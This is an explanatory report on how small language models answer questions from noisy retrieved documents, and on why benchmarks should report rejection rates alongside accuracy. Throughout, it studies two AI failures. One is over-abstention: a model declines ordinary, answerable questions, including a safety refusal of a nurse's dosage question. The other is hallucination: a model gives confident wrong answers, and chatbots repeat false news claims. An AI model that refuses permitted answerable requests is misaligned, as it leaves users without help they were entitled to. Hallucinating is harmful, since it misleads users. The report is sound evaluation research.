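# Abstention and hallucination in small language models answering from noisy context, and why rejection rates need separate reporting

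## Background: answering questions from retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search step fetches documents that seem related to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents included in its input. Since its introduction in 2020, the method has spread to customer support, company file search and chatbots that consult the web, mainly because a language model on its own has only the information it learned in training, which goes out of date and leaves out private documents.

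Retrieval often returns a mix of useful and poor documents. A model may decline to answer even though one of the documents contains the answer, or it may answer wrongly because the documents are poor. Small language models make both errors, and a single accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the document collection into passages, typically up to a few hundred words long, and a separate model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the retriever (the search component) computes its embedding and selects the passages whose embeddings are closest. Many systems also run a keyword search. The top passages, often three to ten, go into the prompt, which is the whole text that the language model receives,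 along with a few lines of instructions and the question. The retrieved passages are the *context*. The model then writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time.

No step in this sequence checks that the retrieved passages contain the answer. The retriever ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used Google Search to collect ten passages for each of 1,000 questions from four public question sets, and found that roughly 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer. That figure probably slightly overstates the share of unhelpful passages, since a passage can support an answer without stating it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Magic Mushroom* (2025) that the share of passages supporting the answer falls as the retriever returns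 more, so fetching more passages does not help much.

Some passages are also false or outdated. Before Apple launched its headset, people speculated that it would be called Reality Pro. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a model whose context contained both this speculation and the announcement of the Vision Pro answered "Apple Reality Pro".

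Stronger models still depend on the search step. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test with questions about long documents, compares a model's score on exactly the right pages with its score on the pages a retriever found. For Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the gap was 35–39 points when the top three retrieved pages missed some of the evidence, and only 1.9–4.2 points when they included all of it. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with all the evidence present. In 87% of the errors that Gemini models made with all the evidence present, they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

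### Small models and why people use them

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of its *parametric knowledge*, meaning whatever it can answer without documents, comes from this stage. The second stage, instruction tuning, continues the training on requests paired with good responses. It trains the model to answer a question, which it might otherwise continue with more questions, and to follow directions such as "if the documents do not contain the answer, say so". RAG systems rely on this ability because a line in the prompt is often the only indication that the model may decline.

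Papers disagree on how large a "small" language model can be. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a model into a mobile app, sets the limit at 3 billion parameters. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets it at 7 billion, and *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) at around 12 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters.

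In this report, a small language model has up to about 8 billion parameters, a size that one ordinary graphics card can handle. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 4 gigabytes. According to *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (2026), this kind of compression is the main thing that lets language models run on devices with 4–8 gigabytes of memory.

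Cost is one reason to accept the limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper in favour of small models, estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one of 70 to 175 billion. Another reason is privacy. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of private messages, which never have to leave a phone if the model runs on it. Privacy matters even more with RAG, where the question, the retrieved passages and the answer can each reveal something private (*As We May Search*, 2026). A law firm that runs both the retriever and the model on its own machines sends none of the three to an outside company. Many people already have a small model without having chosen one, because Google's Chrome browser ships with Gemini Nano and Apple runs its own models on its devices.

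### Gold documents, noise documents and the noise ratio

Suppose someone asks: "In what year did the ferry from Port Hallam to Skerry Island begin running?" The places are invented, and the answer is 1954. The retriever returns five short documents:

1. "The Skerry Island ferry made its first crossing from Port Hallam in April 1954."
2. "Until the Port Hallam ferry started in 1954, people on Skerry Island relied on fishing boats."
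3. "In 2004 the ferry company celebrated fifty years of crossings from Port Hallam to Skerry Island."
4. "Port Hallam council paid a subsidy to the Skerry Island ferry in its opening year, 1954."
5. "The *Marigold*, which opened the Skerry Island route from Port Hallam in 1954, carried forty passengers."

All five are *gold documents*, meaning each contains evidence for the correct answer. Document 3 counts even though it never mentions 1954, because a reader can work out the year from it. A *noise document* is any document in the context that does not support the correct answer, and the *noise ratio* is the share of documents in the context that are noise. The ratio is zero so far, but replacing the documents one at a time raises it and adds a different kind of noise at each step.

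| Replacement | New text | Kind of noise | Noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 5 | "Rye bread keeps longer than white bread." | Unrelated | 0.2 |
| Document 4 as well | "The ferry from Port Hallam to Gannet Island began running in 1961." | On topic but unhelpful | 0.4 |
| Document 3 as well | "The Skerry Island ferry made its first crossing from Port Hallam in 1948." | False | 0.6 |

If we also replace documents 1 and 2 with notes on fares and timetables, the noise ratio reaches 1.0. Nothing in the context then supports 1954, and no model can have learned about an invented ferry in training. The right response is therefore *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the evidence or knowledge seems insufficient.

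Contexts with the same noise ratio can differ greatly in difficulty, because unrelated documents are easier to ignore than documents that agree on a false answer. In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested six models with a gold document alone and then with one of the three kinds of noise added. Scores fell by between 0.2% and 13.43%, and unrelated text did comparatively little harm to the more capable models. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024), which divides noise into more types, also found that false documents did the most damage.

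Unrelated text has even helped in some experiments. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding ten random Wikipedia documents to a prompt with four retrieved documents raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, from 18.7% to 25.0%. The model was doing badly to begin with, so the gain may not carry over to better models. But the result does show that a noise ratio means little unless we know what the noise consists of.

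### The RGB benchmark

The Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, was an early test of how models handle contexts like these. Its questions came from recent news so that models could not simply answer from training. For each question, the researchers fetched ten web pages through Google, cut them into chunks, kept the thirty chunks that best matched the question, and sorted the text into documents with the answer and documents without it. The benchmark has 600 basic questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and models receive five documents with each. Five of the six models tested had 6 or 7 billion parameters, and the sixth was ChatGPT. All six received the same instruction to answer if the documents contained the answer and otherwise to reply that the information was insufficient.

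RGB tests noise robustness and negative rejection as separate abilities. *Noise robustness* is the ability to find the answer when some of the documents are noise. The researchers raised the noise ratio from 0 to 0.8, so at least one document always contained the answer, and measured accuracy. *Negative rejection* is the ability to decline when no document helps. For this test, all five documents were noise, and the researchers measured the *rejection rate*, the share of questions on which the model abstained. In the English results below, ChatGPT judged whether a reply counted as an abstention.

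| Model | Accuracy, no noise (%) | Accuracy, noise ratio 0.8 (%) | Rejection rate, only noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.33 | 76.00 | 45.00 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 93.67 | 70.67 | 25.00 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91.33 | 57.33 | 41.33 |
| Vicuna-7B | 87.67 | 60.33 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.33 | 73.67 | 35.67 |
| BELLE-7B | 83.33 | 64.67 | 32.33 |

ChatGPT again had the highest rejection rate in Chinese, at 43.33%. Even the best of the six models therefore answered more than half of the questions whose documents did not contain the answer.

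"Noise" in these two tests means on-topic documents without the answer, such as reports on the 2021 Nobel Prize for a question about the 2022 one. False documents had a test of their own, with questions that the model could already answer. ChatGPT got 89% of the English ones right with no documents and 9% with false ones, although the prompt had warned it that documents might contain errors. (A further test asked models to combine facts from several documents.)

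These figures are now dated. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, both old models by then, on RGB and again found no rejection rate above 50%. GPT-4o-mini abstained on 12.66% of the questions in one configuration and on 42.66% in another, whose prompt told it to consider whether the documents were credible and sufficient. A rejection rate therefore depends on the prompt and the rest of the system as well as the model.

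RGB's larger limitation is that it reported rejection only when the documents contained no answer, and accuracy only when they did. At a noise ratio of 0.8, with the answer in one of five documents, ChatGLM2-6B failed on 42.67% of the English questions. Some of those failures were wrong answers. For example, when asked for Tesla's quarterly revenue, the model gave the figure for the car business alone. Others may have been abstentions, since the prompt allowed them and the model had the second-highest rejection rate in the noise-only test, but their number can't be determined from the published accuracy figures. Later benchmarks, including that of Zhang and colleagues, report correctness and rejection rate side by side.

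### Two opposite failures

The split matters because reducing one failure can make the other worse. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) divides earlier research into methods that make models answer correctly despite noise and methods that teach them to abstain. It warns that the first group can make a model answer when it should abstain.

Something similar seems to have happened to large commercial chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, as the technology site The Decoder noted, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining replies, which debunked the claim, rose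 from 51% to 65%. Judged by that share alone, the chatbots had improved, even though they repeated false claims about twice as often.

The cause is less clear. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), developers had in the meantime made the chatbots readier to respond and connected them to the web, and some of the earlier non-answers may have been policy refusals unrelated to the evidence. More recent results look better. The rate was just over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), and *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which popular chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods.

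In the ferry example, the first failure occurs when document 1 gives April 1954 as the date of the first crossing, the other four documents are noise, and the model replies that it has insufficient information. This is *over-abstention*, and it leaves the user without an answer that the documents contained. In the second failure, all five documents are noise and the model replies "1961", the year of the Gannet Island ferry. The user now has a wrong date and no reason to doubt it, but an accuracy score gives this reply zero, the same as the first.

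## What counts as an abstention, a wrong answer or a hallucination

Of the two ferry replies above, "insufficient information" is clearly an abstention and "1961" is clearly a wrong answer. Real replies are often harder to classify. A reply may describe the documents as unclear and then give the right year, or it may answer only half of the question. How researchers classify these replies can change a model's rejection rate severalfold.

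### The possible outcomes

A reply that commits to an answer is an attempt. An attempt is a *correct answer* if it matches the reference answer, which the test's makers hold to be true, and a *wrong answer* if it doesn't. A reply that commits to no answer, for lack of evidence or knowledge, is an *abstention*. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted.

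A *hallucination* is a confident answer that neither the evidence nor the facts support. The term is narrower than *wrong answer* because it excludes a wrong guess presented as a guess. Many papers use it more loosely. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies into "correct", "abstain" and "hallucinate", which makes every wrong answer a hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test with questions about things that don't exist, defines the hallucination rate as the share of replies that are not abstentions. That definition works when there is no true answer to give. In RAG, though, a model given only noise documents may still answer correctly from its training, and the definition would count that answer as a hallucination.

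A safety refusal belongs in none of these groups. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusal from abstention by the reason for not answering. A model refuses because answering would be unsafe, even if it could answer, and abstains because it lacks the basis for a reliable answer. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the model replies that it can't help with medication, although the context includes a hospital handbook that states the dose. Counting this as over-abstention would mistake an effect of safety training for a problem with how the model uses documents. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 question sets, leaves out safety questions for this reason. A RAG test should count refusals separately.

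### Hard cases

Suppose the model answers the ferry question with "The documents disagree, but it was probably 1954." The reply gives a year, so it counts as a correct answer under the definitions above. RGB's accuracy check would also mark it correct, because it only tests whether the reply contains the reference answer. Kirichenko and colleagues would probably call it an abstention, since their definition includes replies that express uncertainty or caveats.

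Lim and colleagues also found such mixed replies and had a judging model record separately whether each reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer. This keeps more information, but both labels can apply to one reply. Anyone who reports correctness alongside a rejection rate then has to decide which label takes precedence, or the same reply will count toward both figures. Giving precedence to the attempted answer avoids this double counting but treats "probably 1954" and "1954" alike.

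Partial answers cause even more disagreement. Say the user also asks for the name of the first boat, and the model replies, "It began in 1954. The documents don't name the boat." Kirichenko and colleagues allow a reply that answers only certain parts of the question to count as an abstention. Joren and colleagues grade partly correct answers as "acceptable", which presumably counts towards "correct". Chen and colleagues, who tested two-part questions in RGB, counted it as an error when a model named the most valuable player of one Super Bowl and ignored the other. The same reply could therefore be an abstention, a correct answer or an error. The cleanest treatment is to call it an attempt and give it half a point. If the scoring is strictly right or wrong, the testers need to set a rule before they see the replies.

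Some replies are unreadable, such as an empty string or one phrase repeated until the length limit. Joren and colleagues put empty replies in the same "missing" grade as "I don't know", which mixes technical failures with abstentions. Lim and colleagues keep invalid replies in the total but don't count them as abstentions. That seems better, because a reply with no usable text doesn't show that the model judged the evidence. But anyone who calculates wrong answers by subtracting correct answers and abstentions from the total will count the invalid replies as wrong.

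The remaining two cases arise when the documents contain a false answer. For example, Abdulrazak Gurnah won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, a fact like those in RGB's false-document test. If the documents name someone else and the model still replies "Gurnah", its answer is correct. If the model copies the false name, its answer is wrong but isn't a hallucination in the narrow sense, because the documents support it. The distinction matters because a better document collection would fix a copied error but might not fix an invented one. In RGB's test, the model was supposed to point out that the documents contained factual errors and then give the correct answer.

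### When a model ought to abstain

An abstention is a mistake only if the model should have answered, and researchers use two standards to decide when it should. Under a *context-only standard*, the model should answer only if the documents alone support the answer. Otherwise it should abstain, even if it knows the answer. RGB's prompt sets this standard. Under a *combined standard*, the model should answer whenever the documents and its parametric knowledge together are enough. Joren and colleagues describe this as the ideal.

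Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, divide questions into four combinations, according to whether the context supplies the answer and whether the model knows it already. The two standards differ in only one of them:

| Context supplies the answer | Model knows the answer | Context-only standard | Combined standard |
|---|---|---|---|
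| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

The third row is where a single reply can be both right and wrong. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, someone asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model knows that it was 20 February, but the retrieved text only describes a bobsled event on 14 February, and the model replies "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal. By the context-only standard it is exactly the right reply, and "20 February" would be a failure to abstain. (They pair it with a question about the 2022 Citrus Bowl, an American football game, which the model can't answer from memory. With a document about a different game, "I don't know" is right by both standards.)

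Such cases are common enough to change a result. When all ten documents were irrelevant, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 35.5% of the questions that Zhou and colleagues thought it should answer. All of those abstentions would be correct under the context-only standard.

The context-only standard lets users check answers against a document, prevents the model from relying on outdated training data, and gives every model the same set of answerable questions. The main argument for the combined standard is that a poor search shouldn't make a model less useful than it would be with no search. That argument is persuasive for a casual question about the Olympics, but much less so for a law firm that needs a source for every statement.

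The combined standard is also harder to apply, because someone has to find out what each model knows. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, compared them with the model's single most likely answer, and sorted the questions into four levels from "highly known" to "unknown". The top two levels became "should answer" and the rest "should refuse". They then calculated two rates:

- over-refusal rate = abstentions on "should answer" questions ÷ all "should answer" questions
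- proper refusal rate = abstentions on "should refuse" questions ÷ all "should refuse" questions

Two models could give identical replies to every question and still get different over-refusal rates because one knows more. Zhou and colleagues kept the labels they had assigned without documents, so an abstention on a question the model couldn't answer from memory counts as proper even when the context includes a gold document containing the answer. They advise caution in reading the refusal scores for that setting. In this report, over-abstention depends on what the context contains, so their over-refusal rate doesn't measure it.

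The row of the table that applies to a test question can also change as the test ages. By the time Zhou and colleagues used RGB's news questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B could already answer some of them reliably from memory. Repeating RGB's noise-only test on a recent model is therefore likely to mix questions where the model should clearly abstain with questions where the standards differ on whether it should.

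The prompt should match the grading standard, but it doesn't always. Joren and colleagues told models to answer "using only the provided search results" but gave full credit to correct answers from memory, so a model that followed the instruction could score lower than one that didn't.

### Sufficient context

The context-only standard still needs a test for whether the documents are enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues say that a question has *sufficient context* if some plausible answer exists given the information in the context. The evidence may span several statements, but the reader can't add links that the documents don't state. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not enough to say where Bob was born. It would be enough if the documents also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Context can also be insufficient because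 it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but a mention of Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille does.

When a question is ambiguous, asking the user what they meant may be better than answering or abstaining. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) marks any definite answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, even if it happens to be right.

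The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be true. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately so that a system can check its context while running, without the reference answer. But it means that a context can be sufficient even if it contains no gold documents, and can contain them without being sufficient. If the only document about the Skerry Island ferry's first crossing gives the false date of 1948, the context is sufficient because 1948 is a plausible answer, but it contains no gold document. If two documents say 1954 and one says 1948, as in the last row of the ferry table, the context contains two gold documents. But contradictory information can make a context insufficient, and a strict labeller might well say that it does here. A model that abstained would then be over-abstaining if judged by gold documents, but behaving properly if judged by sufficient context.

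It seems feasible to label automatically whether a context is sufficient to answer a question. On 115 difficult examples with human labels, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 93% of the time. A cruder method, checking whether the reference answer appeared in the context, was right 81% of the time, which is some reassurance about benchmarks that sort documents this way.

Insufficient context alone is still a poor reason to abstain under the combined standard. Joren and colleagues found that large models answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Often the model had learned the answer in training, or the documents supplied a fact it was missing. Some correct answers were probably lucky, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, although the model should not have guessed under either standard.

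### Detecting abstentions

With the definitions settled, somebody still has to find the abstentions among hundreds or thousands of replies. The simplest method is to prescribe a sentence and look for it word for word. RGB's prompt told models to write "I can not answer the question because of the insufficient information in documents" when no document helped. Chen and colleagues counted the replies that contained this content, as well as those that ChatGPT judged to be abstentions in any wording. The table compares the two rejection rates for the noise-only test, in percent; the judged English figures are the ones given earlier:

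| Model | English, judged | English, exact match | Chinese, judged | Chinese, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.00 | 24.67 | 43.33 | 5.33 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 41.33 | 10.33 | 36.33 | 6.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 35.67 | 31.00 | 25.33 | 8.67 |
| Vicuna-7B | 33.33 | 17.00 | 24.67 | 3.37 |
| BELLE-7B | 32.33 | 5.67 | 13.67 | 5.33 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 25.00 | 9.00 | 17.00 | 6.33 |

The method of counting abstentions changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. By exact match, Qwen-7B-Chat abstained most in English and ChatGLM2-6B came fourth; by the judged count, ChatGLM2-6B came second and Qwen third. ChatGPT's judged rate in Chinese was eight times its exact-match rate. Exact matching evidently measures how well a model follows wording instructions as much as how readily it abstains. This is a serious flaw when testing small models, which often follow such instructions loosely.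 The judged figures are probably more accurate, although ChatGPT graded its own replies as well as the other models'.

Exact matching can also misgrade the answers themselves. Joren and colleagues describe a model that replied "August 13, 1896" when the reference answer was "13 August 1896". String matching marked the reply wrong, although a judging model accepted it. String matching can also accept a response that doesn't answer the question. Asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, a model wrote about "the forging of the Rings of Power" without naming the series as the answer, and the check passed it because it contained the expected words.

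A keyword list allows more variation in wording. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) searched replies for seven phrases: "don't know", "do not know", "don't have", "do not have", "can't", "cannot" and "unable". The list flagged the reply "jimmy page is featured on puff daddy's can't hold me down", which is an answer to a question about a song, not an abstention. Step-by-step reasoning causes more false alarms because "cannot" is a common word in arguments. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list flagged 0.2% of replies to trivia questions and 22.1% of replies to yes-or-no questions that called for step-by-step reasoning.

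Keyword lists also miss abstentions. RGB's prescribed sentence has "can not" as two words and contains none of the seven phrases, so a model that followed RGB's instructions perfectly would have a rejection rate of zero under this list.

Suresh and colleagues used the keyword list only as a check. They were training a detector to separate correct answers from everything else, and gave abstentions and wrong answers the same "hallucination" label. This is reasonable if the aim is to find correct answers, but the resulting "hallucination rate" doesn't measure how often a model misled anyone. The check was meant to show that abstentions made up only a small part of the category, and for most of the models it does. For Llama 3.1 8B on the reasoning questions, however, the hallucination label covered 26.9% of replies and the list flagged 22.1% of all replies, so the check doesn't establish that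 abstentions were a small part, although the researchers' manual inspection suggested that many of the flags were false.

Most recent studies give the question and the reply to a judging model, which labels the reply as an abstention or not. Judges cope with unusual wording, but they sometimes miss abstentions and sometimes label other replies as abstentions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a judge and a human agreed on 84 of 100 replies, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge labelled the reply an abstention. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, the judge disagreed with the human majority in only 4 of 200 cases, each time by labelling an abstention where the majority did not. The study had already revised the judge's instructions after the judge failed to recognise partial abstentions.

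The first of these studies accepts the bias on the grounds that it doesn't systematically favour any model. Its check can't establish that, because all 100 replies came from one model, GPT-4o-mini. If some models hedge more than others, a judge that reads hedges as abstentions will inflate those models' rejection rates more.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judges with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's "abstentions" that really were abstentions, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge found. The judge's count equals the true count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so we can work out what each judge would report if the true rejection rate were 40% and its precision and recall stayed the same:

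| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported rate if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 32.1% |

The judges are almost equally accurate, yet two of them would understate the rejection rate by about eight points. The smallest judge comes closest because its false alarms roughly cancel its misses. Correcting a rejection rate therefore requires the judge's precision and recall, not just its accuracy, ideally measured on replies from the models under test. Another weakness is that the judge's prompt included the label for whether the model *should* have abstained. Despite a warning in the prompt that the label could be unreliable, the label may still have biased the judge towards the expected verdict.

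In the remaining method, the prompt requires the model to label its reply in a fixed field, such as "status: answer" or "status: abstain", and a program reads only that field. Joren and colleagues used a related device: the model had to finish with "The answer is:", and a program extracted whatever followed. A stray "cannot" in the middle of an argument then no longer affects the count. However, a small model may omit the field or fill it with something unusable, so broken formatting is again a problem. The field can also disagree with the rest of the reply. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express uncertainty in their working and then give a definite final answer, and a program that read only the last line would miss that uncertainty. Finally, the required field presents abstention as an option on every question. That probably changes how often the model abstains, so a rate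 measured this way may not apply to a system that lets the model reply freely.

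## Reading correctness and rejection rate together

Once every reply has a label, the results of a test come down to three shares. With right-or-wrong scoring, each question ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so:

correct share + wrong share + abstained share = 1

Correctness is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and the rejection rate is the share on which it abstains. It answers the rest incorrectly. Any two of these shares determine the third, but one alone does not determine the other two. A correctness of 60% could come with 40% wrong answers, 40% abstentions, or any mix that adds up to 40%.

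Correctness and rejection rate determine two other figures. *Coverage* is the share of questions the model attempts, or one minus the rejection rate. *Accuracy on attempted questions* is correctness divided by coverage, and it matters most to a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

Suppose a model receives 100 questions about ferry timetables and abstains on 15 of them. A new prompt then raises the number of abstentions to 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on which answers the abstentions replaced:

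| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60 | 25 | 15 | 71% |
| New prompt, replacing ten wrong answers | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |
| New prompt, replacing ten correct answers | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67% |

The rejection rate can't distinguish the second row from the third, and correctness can't distinguish the first from the second.

Real models can differ just as much behind a shared score. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models to describe people, places, works and other subjects without any documents. A first check labelled each reply as an abstention, as "aligned" if it sufficiently resembled the subject's Wikipedia description, or otherwise as "hallucinated". Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned replies 38.80% of the time. But 30.00% of Llama's replies were hallucinated, against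 58.67% of Gemma's, which leaves abstentions at 31.20% and 2.53%. (Aligned replies could still contain wrong details, which a later check looked for.)

A model can score zero on correctness without giving a single wrong answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a small compressed model instructed to answer only from the retrieved text. When that text was off topic, the model abstained on all 147 runs, although it could plainly have answered some of the questions without the text. A model that answered wrongly on all 147 runs would have had the same correctness score.

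### An accuracy score with no rejection rate

Many studies of noise still report only the share of correct answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas and de Souza, 2025) tested 13 models on 300 questions from RGB, raising the noise ratio from 0% to 80%. It ran each test five times with different random selections of documents and counted a reply as correct if the reply contained all the required words.

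Meta's Llama 3 8B fell from an accuracy of 0.933 with no noise to 0.605 with 80% noise. In a typical run, the number of questions without a correct answer rose from about 20 to about 118. The study doesn't report how often the models abstained, so we can't tell how many of those 118 replies were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. RGB's original accuracy figures have the same limitation.

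Wrong answers seem the more likely cause. The prompt was to give the most accurate and concise answer, with no option to decline. Caldas and de Souza suggest that small models copy irrelevant fragments when the context is very noisy. But models sometimes decline even when the prompt doesn't include that option, and we can't tell from an accuracy score how often that happened.

The missing figure also affects the study's comparison of models. The study measures robustness by the drop in accuracy between 0% and 80% noise, so it describes Llama 3 8B (a drop of 0.329) as less robust than the smaller Phi-3 Mini (0.314). If a few more of Llama's failures than Phi's were abstentions, Llama would have the smaller increase in wrong answers, and the ranking would reverse.

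*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to cope with noise, and measured correctness, exact matches and word overlap with the reference answer. Correctness was still 69% when four of five documents were noise. When all the documents were noise, it was often at least as high as with no documents, and *ARMOR* concludes that the training taught the models to reject irrelevant context. That may be right, but the paper gives no rejection rate, so we don't know whether the models abstained or answered wrongly on the questions they didn't get right.

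Leaving out abstentions also causes problems outside academic tests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that one third of a commercial RAG product's failures in pilot runs were abstentions on questions whose answers were in the retrieved context. A developer who saw only the overall score might have tried to make the product more cautious, which would probably have made this problem worse.

### How Magic Mushroom works

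All six people who wrote *ARMOR* had earlier worked on Magic Mushroom, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which does report both measures. Its questions come from two public collections. Natural Questions supplies 7,468 single-hop questions, which one document can answer, and HotpotQA supplies 3,925 multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. The researchers removed questions that were ambiguous or had several acceptable answers. The results below come from a public test set of 1,584 single-hop and 841 multi-hop questions.

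Each question has a pool of 41 documents, from which the researchers draw ten at random to match the chosen noise ratio. Ten of the 41 are gold documents, which GPT-4 produced by rewording the original evidence. With no noise, the model therefore receives ten versions of the same evidence, a much easier context than most search engines provide. The other 31 documents are noise of four types:

- **Distracting noise** (ten documents) is a gold document rewritten to support a wrong answer. One question asks who sings with Shaggy on "It Wasn't Me". The answer is Rikrok, but a distracting document names Sean Paul.
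- **Low-quality noise** (seven) is text on the right topic that contains altered facts, very little information or broken formatting. For a question about the male lead in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Matthias Schoenaerts, one such document describes the casting of Tom Hardy.
- **Inconsequential noise** (seven) is accurate text from near the original evidence on the same Wikipedia page, without the answer. For a question about when Catholic churches were allowed back in England, with the reference answer 1850, one document describes the break with Rome in 1534.
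- **Irrelevant noise** (seven) comes from the Wikipedia pages for other questions.

In the first three examples, the system answered "Sean Paul", "Tom Hardy" and "1534", although a gold document was also in the context.

Because the draw is random, about a third of the noise documents are distracting. At a noise ratio of 50%, the average context has five gold documents and 1.6 distracting ones. At 90%, it has one gold document and 2.9 distracting ones, so false answers outnumber the true one. The false answers can also differ from each other. When asked how many *Beverly Hills Cop* films there are, Llama 3.1 8B replied "four or five or six or seven" (the reference answer was three).

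The prompt tells the model to answer from the documents without explanation. If it can't answer "with certainty" because of insufficient information, it must reply, word for word, "I cannot answer the question." Requiring certainty sets a high bar, since a careful reader of contradictory documents may not be certain of anything. The fixed wording should make abstentions easy to find, but if the researchers counted only exact matches, they will have missed abstentions worded differently, which was a large problem in RGB.

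To grade correctness, GPT-4 compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four scores:

- 0 for a completely incorrect or irrelevant answer
- 1 for a partly correct answer with significant errors
- 3 for a moderately correct answer that lacks some detail or precision
- 5 for a fully correct answer

Scores are divided by five to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness is their average over all questions, given here in percent. To check the grading, people scored 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at each noise ratio, and their average scores were close to GPT-4's. This suggests that GPT-4's averages for that model are reliable, but comparing averages wouldn't reveal errors on individual replies that cancel out.

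When answers can receive partial scores, subtracting correctness and the rejection rate from 100 gives the *lost credit*, the points the model lost on questions it attempted, rather than the percentage of wrong answers. Accuracy on attempted questions likewise becomes an average score per attempt.

### Results for ten models

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with plain RAG, in which the documents go straight into the prompt. (They also tested several methods of reducing the effect of noise.) Besides Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models, the list includes two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and two "R1-Distill" models, which are Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model. All ten are old by now. Each cell in the table gives correctness first and the rejection rate second, for single-hop questions:

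| Model | No noise | 50% noise | 90% noise | Only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.7 / 34.1 | 41.6 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 33.9 | 7.6 / 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 88.0 / 0.6 | 77.3 / 0.7 | 30.9 / 2.3 | 10.5 / 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 / 13.8 | 62.9 / 18.3 | 27.5 / 37.9 | 7.4 / 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 / 2.4 | 73.9 / 2.7 | 44.9 / 4.7 | 18.0 / 5.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84.1 / 5.6 | 74.1 / 5.2 | 45.2 / 11.5 | 22.7 / 13.0 |
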